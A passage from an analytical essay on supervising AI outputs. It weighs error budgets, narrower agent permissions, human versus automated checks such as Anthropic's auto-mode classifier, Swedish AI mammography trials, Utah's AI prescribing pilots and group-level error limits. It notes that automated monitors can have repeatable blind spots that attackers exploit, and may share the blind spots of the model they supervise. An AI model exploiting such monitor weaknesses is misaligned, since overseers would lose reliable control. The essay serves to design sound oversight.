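|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze releases | AI and reviewers perform as before | 295 | 200 |
| Narrow the AI's permissions | The AI loses a fifth of its cases, which contain 60% of its errors | 158 | 160 |
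| Add reviewers | More time per output brings the catch rate back to 80% | 195 | 200 |

Narrowing permissions is the only one of these measures that reduces how many errors the AI makes, so reviewers have fewer to catch. It works best when most of the errors occur in a few kinds of case. People must then handle those cases without the AI, and their mistakes also count, though the table doesn't include them.

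Adding reviewers helps if the existing ones are short of time, but much less if they defer to the AI or lack evidence. Having a second person check everything the first one approved is usually poor value. Using the costs above and the earlier estimates of how many errors a second reviewer catches and how many correct outputs they spoil, this second check would lose about $25,000 a month if the two reviewers were independent, and $41,000 if dependence between them were high.

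An operator can also ask people to make fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code users reject a far larger share of plans than of permission prompts, so larger decisions may get more thought. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who left an agent running from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and found three proposed code changes in the morning. Reading three changes properly is easier than judging every command that led to them. But the agent had by then been acting for seven hours, so this approach is safe only if the intermediate steps can do no lasting damage. It usually needs narrow permissions as well.

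### Replacing human checks with automated ones

The main argument for replacing some human checks is that automated checks can catch more errors. Anthropic's classifier caught 89% of planted dangerous commands, while human testers caught 13.6%. If an automated check in the worked example also caught 89% of errors and wrongly blocked 0.4% of correct outputs, the classifier's rate for ordinary actions, 93 results a month would be wrong, compared with 195 under human review. This comparison favors the automated check because the rates come from a different task and the result depends on someone repairing every blocked error.

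Automated checks also free people for the cases that need them. Before Anthropic released auto mode, a Nuro engineer built a similar system in which a small model approved routine actions, about 90% of the total, and sent sensitive ones to a person. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

Vorwerck writes for Anthropic, which sells the product, and the companies' experience provides little evidence about how many errors escape. The software company Gusto found a blocked action in about 10% of its session records and took this as evidence that the classifier was useful. But a count of blocked actions has the same weakness as an override rate, because it includes mistaken blocks and leaves out everything the classifier missed.

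Automated checks face stronger objections than the source of the evidence. A check may fail on the same kind of case every time, so one blind spot can let through thousands of errors, and an attacker who finds it can exploit it repeatedly. A check that runs on a model similar to the one it supervises may share that model's blind spots. Some laws also require a person to decide, however good the software is.

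The users Vorwerck interviewed still limit what they delegate. One at Gusto checks each action by hand when working on live infrastructure. Engineers at Nuro and the health technology company Garner Health keep a person in charge of messages to colleagues. Nuro also bans the most dangerous commands.

The case for replacing human review with an automated check is strong when a person faces a stream of small approvals and the check has caught more of the same errors in a fair test, but weak when nobody has measured the check on the errors that matter most. After switching, the operator should keep auditing a sample of what the software approves. Otherwise the software's error rate will go unmeasured, as the reviewer's did.

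### One radiologist or two

The best evidence for reallocating human review comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either this double reading or reading with AI support. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the software marked suspicious areas on images with higher risk scores.

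| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group, or about 1.1 per woman instead of 2. Cancers diagnosed between screenings are the closest equivalent of escaped errors in this trial. Their rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. This rules out an increase of more than 20%, which is what the trial was designed to do.

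Most of the rise in sensitivity came from finding more cancers at screening. A drop in cancers diagnosed between screenings contributed less, and the size of that contribution is uncertain. Some of the extra cancers found at screening might never have caused harm. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure this overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. Sensitivity also rose for invasive cancers, so harmless early growths are unlikely to explain the whole gain.

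The trial can't separate the effect of sending the second radiologist only to risky cases from the effect of the AI's marks. Its 80.5% measures the performance of the whole process, not the share of the AI's errors that were caught. A different Swedish trial more directly tested replacing radiologists with AI. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist working with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists (confidence interval 0% to 9% more), and AI alone found 2% fewer (confidence interval 7% fewer to 4% more).

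Few operators can collect evidence like this. The Swedish researchers could count missed cancers by waiting two years, because missed cancers eventually cause symptoms or appear in a later diagnosis, but an unnecessary insurance denial may never be discovered.

### Utah's stages

Utah's prescribing pilots loosen review with much less evidence. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the acne pilot run by Nolla Health. In the first stage, a physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions on its own and a physician reviews them afterwards, every day. In the third, a physician reviews a sample each week. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

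Nolla also limits what the AI can do. It chooses from preapproved treatments applied to the skin, can't prescribe pills and doesn't treat severe acne, so even a wrong choice should rarely be dangerous. These limits probably protect patients more than the first stage does, because even if physicians found no errors in 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still be 3%.

Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations in real cases. An AI with exactly 96% agreement would have only about a 3% chance of passing the first test that Utah set for Legion, which allows four disagreements in 250 requests. This doesn't mean Nolla's AI is worse, because physicians can reasonably prefer different acne creams, while renewing an existing prescription leaves less room for disagreement. An agreement threshold therefore means little until someone has measured how often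 two physicians would agree with each other.

Deciding who may stop a pilot is as important as setting the threshold for stopping it. On 20 April 2026, Utah's Medical Licensing Board strongly recommended suspending Doctronic's renewal pilot, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*, but the pilot continued. Hooper Lundy adds that the reported incidents were rated from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk", based on a comparison with supervising clinicians' decisions. The Utah Department of Commerce replied to the board that it looked forward to involving it more in vetting and oversight. If severity limits had been agreed before the launch, both sides would have known whether those incidents justified a suspension.

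An agreement rate also cannot settle whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs federal approval. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, raised that question with ASCO AI in Oncology and said that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones.

### Harm as an allowance

An error budget of 200 wrong results a month means that the operator plans for up to 200 people to receive one. Critics can fairly object that a person wrongly refused a medicine or a benefit has suffered a wrong, whatever the monthly total. A total can also hide who bears the errors. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 outputs in the worked example concern people from one minority:

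| | Outputs | Wrong results | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 1,000 | 60 | 6.0% |
| Everyone else | 9,000 | 135 | 1.5% |
| Total | 10,000 | 195 | 1.95% |

The service is within its error budget even though members of the minority are four times as likely to receive a wrong result. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which nationality raised families' risk scores, shows that errors concentrating in one group is a real risk.

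A separate limit of 2% for each group would allow only 20 wrong results for the minority and expose the problem. Google sets different targets for different customers, but in its example, paying customers get the better one. For decisions about health or income, the people an error would hurt most should get the strictest limits.

Group limits need their own audits. A random audit of 200 results would include only about 20 from the minority, with a 30% chance of catching none of the minority's errors. Auditing 200 results from the minority alone would detect the problem more than nine times out of ten. But doing this for 20 groups would take 1,000 hours a month, twice as long as the original review. About one group a month would also cross the threshold by chance. The operator also has to know which groups to check and hold data on who belongs to them, which may be sensitive.

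The most serious errors, such as the leak of private contacts in Google's example, should have their own class with an error budget of zero. This can't guarantee that none will happen, but it means the first one triggers a response. If even one would be intolerable, the operator should not let the AI handle those cases.

Statistical limits can't correct an individual case, so everyone who receives a wrong result also needs a way to have it corrected on appeal, even when the service is within its error budget. Appeals can't replace the limits, because so few people appeal.

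These measures largely address the complaint about hidden concentration, at least for groups large enough to audit. They only partly address the complaint about treating harm as an allowance. Every service makes mistakes, including one staffed entirely by people, and refusing to state a limit leaves the number of mistakes unlimited. That is a good reason to set a limit, but it doesn't justify using up whatever remains below it. Google treats its availability target as both a minimum and a maximum, and wants to exceed it only slightly, because extra reliability takes away opportunities to add features. In a service that decides about people, that would mean accepting avoidable harm in order to add features faster. An operator within its budget should still prevent another 50 errors if it can do so cheaply.

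The objection is also stronger when the people who bear the errors gain little from the service. Women in the Swedish trial risked a missed cancer but had a better chance of an early diagnosis. A family suspected of benefit fraud gets no comparable advantage from a faster fraud check. Google's list of people who must agree to a target includes only those inside the company. For a service like the fraud check, a representative of the affected families should also have to agree.
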